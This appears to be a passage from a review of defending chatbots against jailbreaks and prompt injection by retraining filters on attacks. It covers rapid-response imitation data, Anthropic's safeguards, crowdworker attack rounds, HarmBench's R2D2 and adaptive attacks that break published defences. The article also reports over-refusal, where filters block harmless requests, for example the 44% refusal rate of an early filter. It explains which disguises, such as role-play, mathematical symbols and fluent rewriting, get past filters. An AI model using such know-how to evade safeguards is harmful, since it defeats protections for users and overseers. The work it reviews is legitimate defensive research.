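The imitations were essential to the best result. A filter trained on repeated copies of one attack can't learn whether the disguise, the topic or a chance turn of phrase matters. Imitations keep the disguise and change the topic, so the disguise becomes the most reliable clue. Averaged over original and altered strategies, attacks on the fine-tuned filter succeeded 12% of the time without imitations and about 1.3% with the full set. Peng and colleagues repeated the smaller training sets until they were as large as the full one, so extra training can't explain this gain, though it might explain He and Glass's.

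Using a stronger language model to write the imitations helped less than producing more of them. Moving from the weakest model to the strongest lowered the success rate of attacks against the fine-tuned filter by about 40%, though not steadily, and made little difference to the other methods. Some imitations were also useless. One that was supposed to ask for a bomb instead asked how to make a warning signal for a neighbourhood emergency. Training a filter to treat that as an attack teaches it to block a reasonable question.

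The benchmark might not reveal such damage. Its harmless prompts are ordinary messages that people sent to ChatGPT, and the fine-tuned filter refused only slightly more of them than before. Peng and colleagues think this is partly because the filter had trained on messages from the same collection. A filter that blocked every message written in code could also pass this check easily.

### Where imitations stop helping

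The altered versions in *Rapid Response* all belong to strategies that the filter had seen. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor, a Chinese security company, updates its deployed filter to handle new threats. Staff first confirm that a threat is getting through and supply at least 30 examples. If the threat is a new way of disguising requests, language models work out its rewriting rules and apply them to a stock of harmful and harmless requests. If it is a new kind of harm, the models imitate the examples directly. Each round produces about 4,000 samples, and the system then trains a new filter on the data it has kept from every round.

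Ming and colleagues tested each version of the filter on six threats, including those it had not yet trained on. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a filter misses harmful messages or blocks harmless ones.

| Threat, in order of its fix | Original filter | Just before its own fix | After its own fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
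| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could injure people | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

A threat's own fix raised its score by 11 to 74 points, and fixes for other threats raised it by 3 to 11. Some of these threats are new topics, such as gambling, so it is unsurprising that they required their own examples. But learning one way of disguising a request didn't help much with another either. Training on classical Chinese left the score for mathematical symbols slightly lower, at 57.4.

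The fixes carried over well to attacks that used the same kind of disguise. Ming and colleagues recreated a published attack that uses mathematical symbols and kept it out of training. The filter's score on this attack rose from 77.3 to 92.4 in the round that covered symbols. Training on imitations therefore seems to protect against other people's versions of the same disguise, but only slightly against new kinds.

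More training on known threats can weaken a chatbot's defenses against unknown ones. In the role-play round, an extra stage of reinforcement learning raised the scores on all five threats covered so far but lowered the score on mathematical symbols, an untrained threat, from 73.2 to 68.7. This was one case, and in an earlier round the same stage raised the score on an untrained threat by two points.

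For role-play attacks, the filter improved almost entirely by blocking fewer harmless messages, which the F1 scores don't show. The original filter caught 97% of role-play attacks but also blocked 67% of harmless role-play messages. After training on harmless requests in the same form, a filter caught 98% of the attacks and blocked 1.7% of the harmless messages.

Between April and June 2026, Sangfor's system closed 14 of 15 new threats without handing them back to staff. The exception was an attack in a language with little training text. A developer can only generate variants of attacks that its language models can imitate, and the models are weak in such languages, so the filter had poor examples to learn from.

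### Fixing quickly instead of in advance

If imitations reliably cover variants of a known attack, a developer could focus on reacting quickly instead of trying to anticipate every strategy. Peng and colleagues argue for this approach, noting that attackers have publicly broken advanced defences within hours of release and that a decade of research on protecting image classifiers brought little progress. Reacting quickly requires weaker generalization, since each fix has to hold only until someone finds a different strategy. The risk is that after every fix, a new attack will be just as easy to find as the last one.

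Anthropic built this approach into the safeguards it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the results of *Rapid Response* are an important reason the company thinks it can repair its filters within days or weeks.

Anthropic also tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming. It split them by date, generated imitations of the older half and trained a filter on those imitations. The attack success rate on the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). A split by date is more realistic than a random one because a real fix always comes before the attacks it has to stop. But the people who wrote the newer attacks were working against earlier filters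 and had no chance to adapt to the retrained one.

Training the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took another one or two hours, although deploying it could take days. The new filter also raised false alarms on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expects that adding harmless biology examples would correct this. It also expects some attacks to get past this kind of retraining entirely, and allows weeks to months to build a different defence.

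A more public case came in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak that got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, provide an exploit. The US government responded with export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw the model, and lifted them after 19 days. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers only the found attack. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic passes blocked requests to another model, Opus 4.8, to soften the effect. It has also started a programme for researchers to submit further jailbreaks.

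All of this depends on noticing new attacks in time. Anthropic pays up to $26,000 for reports of jailbreaks that work across a whole range of weapons questions, hires firms to watch public forums and black markets, and runs slower but more accurate classifiers over past conversations. OpenAI relies on its automated attacker for Atlas and, according to ITPro, prioritizes training against the attacks that still work.

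Automatic detection is limited because the attacks that a filter misses often look normal. The filter in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updates itself when incoming prompts seem unusual. When Ming and colleagues tested it on their six threats, it never reacted to the two kinds of misinformation, whose wording was unremarkable. Sangfor's system instead compares the meaning of each message with its training data and alerts staff when it finds a cluster of at least 30 unfamiliar messages, by which point at least 30 people or programs may have tried the attack.

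Developers could save effort by letting a detector label its own training data. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that a detector trained on one month of messages got worse over the next nine, but that regular retraining on its own labels let it keep up. This worked because jailbreaks changed slowly. If an entirely new strategy appeared, the detector might label it harmless and then train on that wrong label. Sangfor still has a person confirm every new threat, partly so that attackers can't get misleading examples into the training data.

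Even quick detection comes after an attack has first succeeded, so the approach suits some harms much better than others. Anthropic assumes that someone trying to build a weapon would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. It expects a publicly known jailbreak good enough for this purpose to be available on no more than about one day in five to ten. The days without one would interrupt a long project. Someone who needs only one answer could wait for the next working jailbreak, and Anthropic accepts that its protection is weaker in that case. An attacker who finds a jailbreak and keeps it private could also use it for longer.

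Fixing an offensive chatbot quickly matters most when many people can see its replies. A museum can probably tolerate one rude answer to one visitor while its developers prepare a fix. But Tay was insulting people in public, so even the 16 to 24 hours that Sangfor's system needs for a new threat would have been too long.

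## Rounds of human attack on chatbot filters

Developers can go through round after round in which each fix stops the last attack but equally easy new ones remain. The number of attacks fixed doesn't show whether they are making progress, so they have to check whether each successful attack takes more effort than the one before, whether old attacks start working again after later fixes, and whether the gains hold in a different setting, such as whole conversations instead of single messages.

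Between 2019 and 2022, several research teams paid people to attack language models and then retrained the models on the results. The models were small by today's standards, but the experiments are still useful because the teams recorded how hard the attackers had to work.

### Three rounds against one filter

Dinan and colleagues, mostly at Facebook AI Research, started with a filter trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, a tenth of them offensive. Crowdworkers then tried to write offensive messages that the filter would mark as safe. "Offensive" meant anything that wouldn't be "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". The workers could earn up to five points in a session, with two tries at each point, but the points had no cash value.

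The researchers collected 1,000 successful messages and retrained the filter on most of them, along with the Wikipedia comments and some harmless chat. The workers then attacked again. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original filter and the latest one. The average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

The share of messages that got through fell from 74.3% in the first round to 31.1% in the second and 18.3% in the third, so a worker needed about 1.3, 3.2 and 5.5 messages per success. By this measure the filter became four times as hard to beat, although sending five or six messages is still very little work.

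The share of the workers' messages that got past the original filter rose from 74% to 76% and then to 83%. It should have fallen if the workers had run out of ideas or lost interest. They were apparently getting better at attacking, and retraining more than offset their improvement.

To compare the filters, Dinan and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision (*P*) is the share of flagged messages that really are offensive, and recall (*R*) is the share of offensive messages that the filter flags:

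F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Each round's held-out test contained 100 attacks and 900 harmless messages. In the third-round test, the final filter flagged 67 messages, of which 50 were attacks. Its precision was 74.6% and its recall 50%, for an F1 score of 59.9 out of 100.

The researchers also collected 3,000 ordinary offensive messages from workers who had no filter to beat, and trained other filters on these messages. They also trained every filter in the table on the Wikipedia comments.

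| Test messages | Original filter | Ordinary messages added | Round 1 attacks added | Rounds 1–2 added | Rounds 1–3 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| Round 1 attacks | 0 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Round 2 attacks | 0 | 31.8 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Round 3 attacks | 0 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 |

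An attack counted only if the original filter and the latest filter both marked it as safe, so those filters necessarily score 0 on attacks from that round. Almost any new filter would have caught some of them, so the rise from 0 to 59.9 in the bottom row does not measure the benefit of training.

Workers did not attack the filter trained on ordinary offensive messages, so the way the attacks were collected did not force its scores to zero. It did reasonably well on attacks from the first round but caught only 8 in 100 from the third. As the workers adapted to stronger filters, their messages became less like ordinary insults. Dinan and colleagues conclude that a filter must be trained on attacks to withstand them.

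The final filter's score of 59.9 is weaker evidence than it seems, because that filter was trained on 800 other attacks from the same round. It still missed half of the held-out ones. The filter trained only on first-round attacks caught 22 of the 100 third-round attacks, but this figure is probably too low, since those attacks had to get past a later filter that was also trained on the first-round data. The workers' scores are a better guide to how the filters handle unseen attacks, because the workers were inventing new attacks against the filter as it stood.

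Retraining the filter on later rounds of attacks raised the share of first-round attacks it caught from 70% to 81% and then 86%, probably because each retraining included all the earlier attacks.

The filter also flagged more harmless comments after the three rounds. On the Wikipedia test, its precision fell from 85% to 71%, while its recall rose from 82% to 86%. For every 100 offensive comments in the test, the original filter caught 82 and wrongly flagged 14 harmless ones, while the final filter caught 86 and wrongly flagged 35. The filter trained on ordinary offensive messages kept a precision of 82%, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the drop. The workers' scores may have fallen partly because the filter had become more likely to flag any message, whether offensive or harmless.

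### New wording, then a new setting

The attacks contained much less swearing than ordinary offensive messages. About 18% of the ordinary offensive messages contained a listed obscenity, compared with 2.6% of first-round attacks and 1.2% of third-round ones. The original filter already caught most swearing, which partly explains the difference. The share containing the word "not" rose from 2.8% of ordinary messages to 5.8% of first-round attacks and 9.8% of third-round ones.

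People compared 100 ordinary messages with 100 first-round attacks without knowing where each message came from. Figurative language appeared in 11% of the ordinary messages and 19% of the attacks, while 8% of the ordinary messages and 14% of the attacks required knowledge of the world. One attack used the phrase "snakes hiding in the grass", in which no single word is offensive. Three rounds had pushed the attackers towards implicit toxicity, which is harm conveyed without openly offensive words.

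Dinan and colleagues then showed workers part of a conversation between two people and had them write the next reply, but the filters still received only the reply. "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless in most conversations but harmful as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?" Without the question, a filter can't distinguish the two cases, so more rounds of attack on single messages wouldn't have solved the problem.

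Attacks became much easier in this round, but how much easier is unclear. The average score rose from 1.6 to 2.89, undoing part of the gain. Dinan and colleagues also report that 76.8% of the messages in this round got past both filters, which would mean an average score of about 4.7 with two tries per point. The two measures agree closely in the first three rounds, so one of the figures for this round may be wrong or may count something different.

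The researchers recovered some of the lost performance by redesigning the filter to read the conversation, with the latest message marked off from the rest. After training on the new attacks, this version had an F1 score of 66.4, compared with 59.0 for the same kind of filter when it saw only the latest message. A simpler classifier, which averages the meanings of all the words it reads, got worse when it saw the conversation, falling from 37.1 to 23.6.

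### Attacks on the chatbot itself

In those experiments, people tried to get their own insults past a filter, but someone attacking a chatbot usually wants the chatbot to produce the insult. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) therefore paid crowdworkers to provoke chatbots into offensive replies during 14-turn conversations. Three other people checked the labels. The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, contains 5,784 conversations, and Perez and colleagues later used it to train their judge.

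The instructions affected which attacks the workers found. Many workers began by swearing at the chatbot, which existing filters easily detect. When the researchers suggested open questions about sensitive topics instead, the workers wrote fewer offensive messages and drew more offensive replies. A fix trained on the conversations with swearing would have had far fewer examples of subtler attacks.

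The odds of an offensive reply also rose by about 15% with each step of a conversation. Xu and colleagues think the workers were learning the particular chatbot's weaknesses. The chatbot's offensive replies may also have made further ones more likely, an effect Perez and colleagues later saw in their own chatbot.

The team trained three filters, all of them partly on the Wikipedia comments and the ordinary offensive messages. It tested them on both the earlier attacks on filters and the new attacks on chatbots. The table gives their F1 scores.

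| Filter | Earlier attacks on filters | New attacks on chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 256 million parameters, trained on earlier attacks | 80.4 | 61.0 |
| 622 million parameters, trained on earlier attacks | 85.9 | 60.7 |
| 622 million parameters, trained on both kinds | 83.9 | 80.8 |

More than doubling the size of the filter raised its score on the familiar kind of attack by 5.5 points but did not improve its score on the new kind. The extra learning in the larger network was specific to the attacks in its training data. Training on examples of the new kind raised the score on that kind by 20 points and lowered the score on the earlier attacks by only two points.

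The gap between the two kinds of attack is probably larger than the difference in scores. F1 tends to be higher when more of the test messages are offensive, because false alarms then make up a smaller share of what the filter flags. About 36% of the messages in the new test were offensive, compared with 10% in the earlier one.

The tests differed in several ways, including who was talking to whom and how much depended on context. Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of context by training a filter on the new attacks but giving it only the latest message. It scored 78.3, so most of the improvement came from training on the new attacks and only a little from including the earlier conversation.

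They then attached the filters to BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. Each filter checked both the user's message and the chatbot's planned reply. If it flagged either, the chatbot changed the subject and proposed a random topic, such as the singer Gary Numan. Human judges rated one reply in each of 180 saved conversations in which people had attacked chatbots:

| Chatbot | Safe replies |
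|---|---|
| No filter | 55.0% |
| Dinan and colleagues' conversation filter | 78.2% |
| Xu and colleagues' filter, trained on earlier attacks | 87.2% |
| Xu and colleagues' filter, trained on both kinds | 94.4% |

In friendly conversations, the best filter in the table changed the subject in only 0.3% of replies, compared with 2.6% for the filter trained on earlier attacks alone. The best filter therefore did not succeed by avoiding every question. However, friendly small talk includes few borderline questions, so the filter may change the subject more often when users ask them.

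The researchers also tried rewriting the chatbot's training examples instead of using a separate filter, so that the chatbot would learn to change the subject wherever the filter trained on earlier attacks would have been triggered. This chatbot gave safe replies 75.6% of the time, compared with 87.2% with the filter in place.

The test used a fixed set of 180 conversations from attacks on six earlier chatbots, thirty from each. None of those chatbots had the filter trained on both kinds of attack, so none of the attackers were trying to get around it. Thirty of the conversations did come from people attacking the chatbot with the 87.2% filter, which may have made the newer filter look better by comparison. The test also ends after one reply, so an attacker can't try another approach after the chatbot changes the subject. Even for attacks of this kind, ten unsafe replies out of 180 are consistent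 with a true failure rate of about 3% to 10%.

The live attacks give some reason for caution about the static test result. In those attacks, 29.4% of replies from the chatbot with no filter were offensive, compared with 22.4% from the one with Dinan and colleagues' filter. That is a relative reduction of 24%, compared with 52% in the static test. Xu and colleagues warn against using the live figures to compare chatbots, because the workers' skill changed during the collection. They report no live figure for the most important filter, their best one.

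Some of the remaining failures came from simple questions. When asked "If no one could see, would you kill another person?", the chatbot with the best filter in the table said that it was a tough question and that it didn't know if it could. The question contains no insult or swearing, and it resembles the "invisible" questions that Perez and colleagues later used successfully.

### Counting the minutes

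In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether training on attacks could almost eliminate a particular kind of failure. They measured the attackers' effort by timing them.

One system continued short excerpts from fan fiction by one sentence, and a filter had to reject any sentence in which somebody got hurt. Attackers wrote stories with an injury that the filter would miss. They worked by hand in the first round, and GPT-3 paraphrased their successful attacks in the second. For the third round, the researchers built a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the filter's score. Clicking a word showed replacements ranked by how much each would lower the score.

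| Attackers' method | Original filter | Filter after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 minutes per success | 44 minutes per success |
| With the tool | 13 minutes per success | 26 minutes per success |

Training roughly doubled the time per successful attack with either method, although the 44-minute figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 31 to 67 minutes). In the main comparison, which used the tool, the researchers randomly assigned workers to filters each day without telling them which filter they had, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain the result. Extra data can't explain it either, because every filter trained on the same number of examples, with attacks replacing ordinary ones.

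However, the tool removed about as much protection as three rounds of training had added. An attacker with the tool needed 26 minutes to beat the final filter, not much longer than the 20 minutes an attacker without it needed to beat the original.

Old attacks stayed blocked, and later filters caught more of the attacks that had beaten earlier ones. The attacks that beat the final filter worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that these weaknesses had been there from the start. Unlike Dinan and colleagues' filter, this one did not become stricter. It rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences both before and after the three rounds.

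The remaining failures also seemed milder, though this comparison rests on one researcher's ratings of ten stories per filter. In that sample, the worst attack on the original filter mentioned a character losing a hand, while the worst attack on the final one only implied that a character's father had died. However, a researcher who used the tool for about an hour got the final filter to accept a sentence in which a man's heart explodes and he dies instantly. The paid workers had mostly found indirect injuries, so their results gave little indication that the filter could miss such a direct one.

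Later in 2022, the team wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (Ziegler, 2022) that their original announcement had been too positive, and described a similar blatant failure that took about 40 minutes to find. They also suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the filter recognising telltale signs of their own attacks. If so, the filter had learned to flag a style of writing without getting much better at detecting injuries.

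The researchers gave several likely reasons. Many workers had found a simple trick and used it repeatedly, and the researchers had updated the filter only once while collecting attacks with the tool. They had also told workers to push the filter's score as low as possible, which encouraged borderline injuries instead of blatant ones. The filter, with about 300 million parameters, was too small to learn much from roughly 6,000 attacks. With an ordinary 50% cut-off, it would have passed more than 99% of the validation stories written with the tool. It caught attacks only because the researchers had set it to reject anything with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of containing an injury.

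The team thought frequent small rounds might have worked better. Once a filter learns to block a popular trick, attackers have to try something else, which makes the next round of training data more varied.

### Twenty rounds, and a comparison with ordinary data

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, had already tried repeated rounds of human attack on a different task. Their model read a paragraph and decided whether a given sentence followed from it. One group of workers wrote sentences to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round, about once a day, for 20 rounds. A second group attacked a model that never changed, and a third wrote sentences without a model to attack. All three groups wrote about the same ten paragraphs so that 20 rounds could cover them thoroughly.

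Workers fooled the retrained model less and less often, while the success rate against the unchanged model stayed roughly constant. Fatigue or a shortage of ideas is therefore unlikely to explain the decline. By this measure, the retrained model became harder to attack over a much longer run than Dinan and colleagues had tried.

Experts then wrote about 1,000 test sentences on the same paragraphs without trying to fool any particular model. The model trained on all 20 rounds of changing attacks got 84.4% of them right and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary sentences. Human readers got 93.2% right. For the first four rounds, however, training on ordinary sentences gave better results. Wallace and colleagues suggest that varied and difficult examples are hard to learn from in a small set and help only when there are more of them.

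One likely reason for the eventual benefit is that the attacks contained fewer accidental clues to the right answer, so a model trained on them had less opportunity to succeed by picking up on habits of phrasing. A model given the workers' sentences without the paragraphs could guess the right answer 75.4% of the time for ordinary sentences and 69.7% for those written against the changing model.

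After twenty rounds, the model was better at the ten paragraphs but not measurably better on other texts. On two standard tests with different material, all three training methods left the model about as accurate as it had been before the experiment.

Training on attacks can also make a model worse on other material. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions about Wikipedia passages either to fool a model or with no model involved. Because the assignment was random and the training sets were the same size, any difference between the resulting models should come from how the workers wrote the questions.

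Models trained on the attacks usually did better on other people's attacks than models trained on ordinary questions. A model called RoBERTa answered 21.9% of questions from an earlier attack collection exactly right after training on the attacks, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. But across 12 other datasets, training on ordinary questions usually worked better. For a model called BERT, it was significantly better on nine of them, and better by more than ten percentage points on six. On biomedical questions, BERT got 35.1% exactly right after training on ordinary questions and 23.5% after training on attacks.

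The attackers had apparently concentrated on questions the model tended to get wrong. One sample of ordinary questions included 148 that began with "when", but a matching sample of successful attacks included only 50, probably because BERT was already good at dates. A model trained on those attacks therefore saw many examples of its weak points and few of anything else. Models trained on a random selection of the attackers' questions, including failed attacks, typically did better than models trained only on successful ones. Chatbot developers who discard failed attacks may be losing useful training data.

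These results are consistent with those of Wallace and colleagues. Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round, and training on ordinary data also gave better results in the early rounds of Wallace and colleagues' longer experiment. Neither study involved offensive language, but Dinan and colleagues' filters followed a similar pattern. Filters trained on attacks scored best on attacks, and the filter trained on ordinary offensive messages scored best on ordinary ones (88.0, against 83.7 for the filter trained on all three rounds of attacks).

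A single filter can do well on both ordinary offensive messages and attacks. Xu and colleagues trained their filters on both, and even the smaller one scored 90.7 on ordinary offensive messages and 80.4 on the earlier attacks. Both scores beat those of Dinan and colleagues' filters, although Xu and colleagues credit part of the improvement to better initial training.

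## From one automated search method to other methods and to people

People wrote the attacks in those experiments. Software can write far more of them, but a developer who trains a chatbot on one program's attacks still has to defend it against attacks from other programs and from people. In published results, the protection this training gives against those other attacks ranges from almost complete to none.

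### Training against one gradient-guided search

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested 33 language models and defences against 18 attack methods. One of the defences was their own, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which trains a model on attacks from only one of those methods, GCG.

GCG needed about 20 minutes to build a single attack on a model with 7 billion parameters, too long to start from nothing at every training step. Mazeika and colleagues therefore kept a pool of 180 half-built attacks, each with a harmful reply as its target. In each round, their program picked eight attacks at random, improved each with five steps of GCG against the chatbot as it then stood, and adjusted the chatbot to reduce the sum of three losses:

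- −log(1 − *P*(harmful reply | attack)), which is high when the attack is likely to work
- −log *P*(refusal | attack), which is high when the chatbot is unlikely to give a standard refusal
- the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, which keeps the chatbot usable

Every 50 rounds, the program restarted a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The full 500 rounds took 16 hours on eight graphics chips.

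The natural comparison is Zephyr 7B, which has the same base model and a similar training recipe, but without the attacks. The table's attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the model did, or clearly tried to do, what the attacker wanted. TAP, a method related to PAIR, uses a language model to explore several lines of rewriting at once.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Relative reduction |
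|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (used in training) | 69.5% | 5.5% | 92% |
| PEZ (gradient-guided) | 62.5% | 2.9% | 95% |
| AutoPrompt (gradient-guided) | 60.5% | 5.5% | 91% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 66.0% | 13.6% | 79% |
| Plain harmful requests | about 66% | 14.2% | 78% |
| Few-shot generation by a language model | 62.0% | 43.5% | 30% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 18% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9% |

The protection carried over almost fully to other gradient-guided searches, which produce odd strings much like GCG's, but hardly at all to PAIR and TAP, which write ordinary sentences. On the 200 simplest kinds of harmful request, R2D2 complied with 1% when asked plainly. GCG never succeeded on these requests, but TAP succeeded 76.5% of the time.

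The human-written jailbreaks were a fixed collection, not written with R2D2 in mind, which makes their figure less encouraging than it looks. PAIR and TAP, by contrast, use the chatbot's replies to revise their attacks. This can explain only part of the gap in results, because TAP attacks copied from another model still succeeded against R2D2 54.3% of the time. R2D2 seems to be vulnerable to fluent rewriting even when the attacks aren't adapted to its replies.

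R2D2 also had a lot of room to improve on Zephyr, which complied with about two-thirds of plain harmful requests, so simply learning to refuse would have stopped many of the attacks in the table. Llama 2 7B Chat is the same size and had more conventional safety training. GCG succeeded against it more often than against R2D2 (32.5% of the time), but PAIR and TAP succeeded much less often (9.3% each). A developer who compared the two models using GCG alone would pick R2D2, even though attacks that use ordinary rewriting succeed against it five or six times as often.

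Ehghaghi and colleagues later saw the reverse in Qwen3-4B, where safety training on natural-language attacks helped against PAIR but not against GCG. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that developers may need to train on several kinds of attack.

The training slightly reduced R2D2's general ability. It scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, compared with 6.5 for a standard chatbot built on the same base model. MT-Bench isn't designed to reveal over-refusal.

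### Fifteen harmful requests

The defence in *AttentionSwitch*, which worked almost as well when trained on plain harmful requests alone, seems to contradict R2D2's results. It needed only 15 harmful requests and 15 harmless ones. The researchers also trained versions on human-written jailbreaks alone and on GCG attacks alone, and tried nine kinds of attack on five models, with these average results:

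| Harmful training examples | Attacks rejected | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 96.44% | 10.32% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 98.32% | 11.12% |
| GCG attacks | 97.18% | 11.44% |
| All three kinds | 96.58% | 10.08% |

Even the version trained only on GCG attacks rejected 92% of PAIR attacks, while R2D2 rejected 52%. Over-refusal hardly changed from before this training, when the models refused 8.64% of the borderline requests.

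Part of the explanation is that the five models already refused many harmful requests, rejecting 71% of the attacks on average without the defence. The researchers also trained each model on the kind of refusals it already gave, so the training only had to strengthen existing behaviour, whereas R2D2 had to teach a base model to refuse.

The mix of attacks also affects the rejection rate. Six of the nine kinds were gradient-guided searches, and the other three were plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and PAIR. R2D2 would have scored well on this mix, even though PAIR beats it nearly half the time. In the *HarmBench* results, the same six searches succeeded against R2D2 only 3.2% of the time on average, and all nine kinds together succeeded about 10.5% of the time, which is a rejection rate of almost 90%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different harmful requests and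 judges.

The main test also used attacks that weren't adapted to the defence. In a separate test, the researchers ran GCG and PAIR directly against defended models. The success rates for the undefended models are identical in both tests, which suggests that the main test replayed attacks built before the defence was in place. The table gives attack success rates for the version trained on plain requests, averaged over the five models.

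| Attack | No defence | Main test | Run against the defended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 30.5% | 4.4% | 11.1% |
| PAIR | 51.1% | 6.2% | 18.5% |

Attacks succeeded almost three times as often when the search could respond to the defence. The increase was largest for Llama 3.1, where PAIR's success rate rose from 1.7% to 21.7%, not far below the 28.5% with no defence.

Even in the harder test, however, the defence cut the success of both GCG and PAIR by about 64%, although it had trained on neither. R2D2 cut PAIR's success by only 18%. Plain requests may therefore be better training material than a single search method's attacks, at least for a model that can already refuse. But the attackers were standard programs that nobody had redesigned for this defence, and the test included no human attackers.

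### Attackers who respond to the fix

Nasr and colleagues used stronger attackers, and most of the protection disappeared. Three of the 12 defences they tested were models trained on existing attacks. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, and StruQ, a defence against prompt injections, failed in every test case. The third, MetaSecAlign, is also meant to stop prompt injections. Attacks on it had a published success rate of 2% on a static test set, but an automated search reached 96%.

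MetaSecAlign was trained on tasks that didn't involve tools but tested as an agent that uses them, so the test changed the setting as well as the attacks. The result doesn't show how much of the failure came from the new setting and how much from the stronger attacker.

The training did make the attack harder. MetaSecAlign is a modified version of Llama 3.3 70B, and the search typically needed 37 queries to beat it, compared with 14 for the original model. The difference might matter to an attacker who has to pay for each query or risks getting banned, but 37 queries is not a serious obstacle for a program.

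At least three of the other defences were filters that their developers had trained on known attacks and harmless prompts. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model behind the filter, the search succeeded in 94% of cases against PromptGuard, 90% against Protect AI's detector and 71% against PIGuard, compared with 100% without a filter. But PIGuard also reduced the share of users' tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

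The benchmark's fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, while the search succeeded 75% of the time. Any fix for that model would therefore have looked perfect when tested against the fixed attack.

Nasr and colleagues compare these failures to a decade of work on image classifiers. Training classifiers on attacks computed in advance failed as soon as attackers adapted. Training helped only when developers kept rebuilding the attacks as the classifier changed, and only against the kinds of attack they had used. R2D2's results fit this pattern well, since its developers rebuilt the attacks during training and its protection was strong against gradient-guided search but weak against other attacks.

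More than 500 people also attacked some of these defences in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. They attacked AI agents and revised their attempts after watching each agent's reasoning and actions. Both the people and the automated search attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries for each. For every combination, at least one person succeeded, even though the participants didn't know whether a defence was in place.

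The comparison favors the people, because they had many attempts at each combination and the search had only one run. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Running the search several times might have closed the gap with the best person.

For a public chatbot, however, the collective result is the relevant one, because anyone can try to break it and a successful attack can spread to people who couldn't have found it. A developer who relied on one run of a search program would have missed the weaknesses in almost a third of the combinations that people broke.

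### People against machine-written training data

Anthropic has studied the same question on a larger scale by training filters mostly on machine-written examples and then paying people to try to get past them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. For chemical weapons, for example, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids purifying restricted chemicals.

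A language model without safety training then wrote requests and replies on both kinds of topic. Software translated, paraphrased and disguised these examples, and a language model wrote more attacks from descriptions of known jailbreak techniques. One filter was trained to check the user's message, and another to check the chatbot's reply as it appeared and cut it off if it became harmful.

The researchers invited 405 people to attack an early version, and about 183 actively took part. Each had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about weapons. The prize was up to $15,000. The researchers estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours in total (90% confidence interval roughly 3,200 to 7,400).

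None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nine reports answered more than six questions in that much detail. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered a total of six across all their reports.

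In many of the better reports, participants exploited the grading more than the filters. They reworded questions to sound innocent, or drew out very long answers that earned some points. The protection may therefore have been somewhat better than the scores suggest. The apparent universal jailbreak in one report resulted from a software error that let the chatbot keep writing briefly after the filter had signaled it to stop.

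The early version was also far too strict to use. It refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, so part of its success came from blocking almost everything that looked suspicious.

A later version, trained to recognise chemical weapons questions, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, though the increase was larger for chemistry questions. This version blocked more than 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from its training data, compared with 14% for the chatbot without filters. But the attempts were fixed in advance, and the researchers had chosen the filters' cut-offs using the wider collection that the attempts came from. The people in the contest had not attacked this version.

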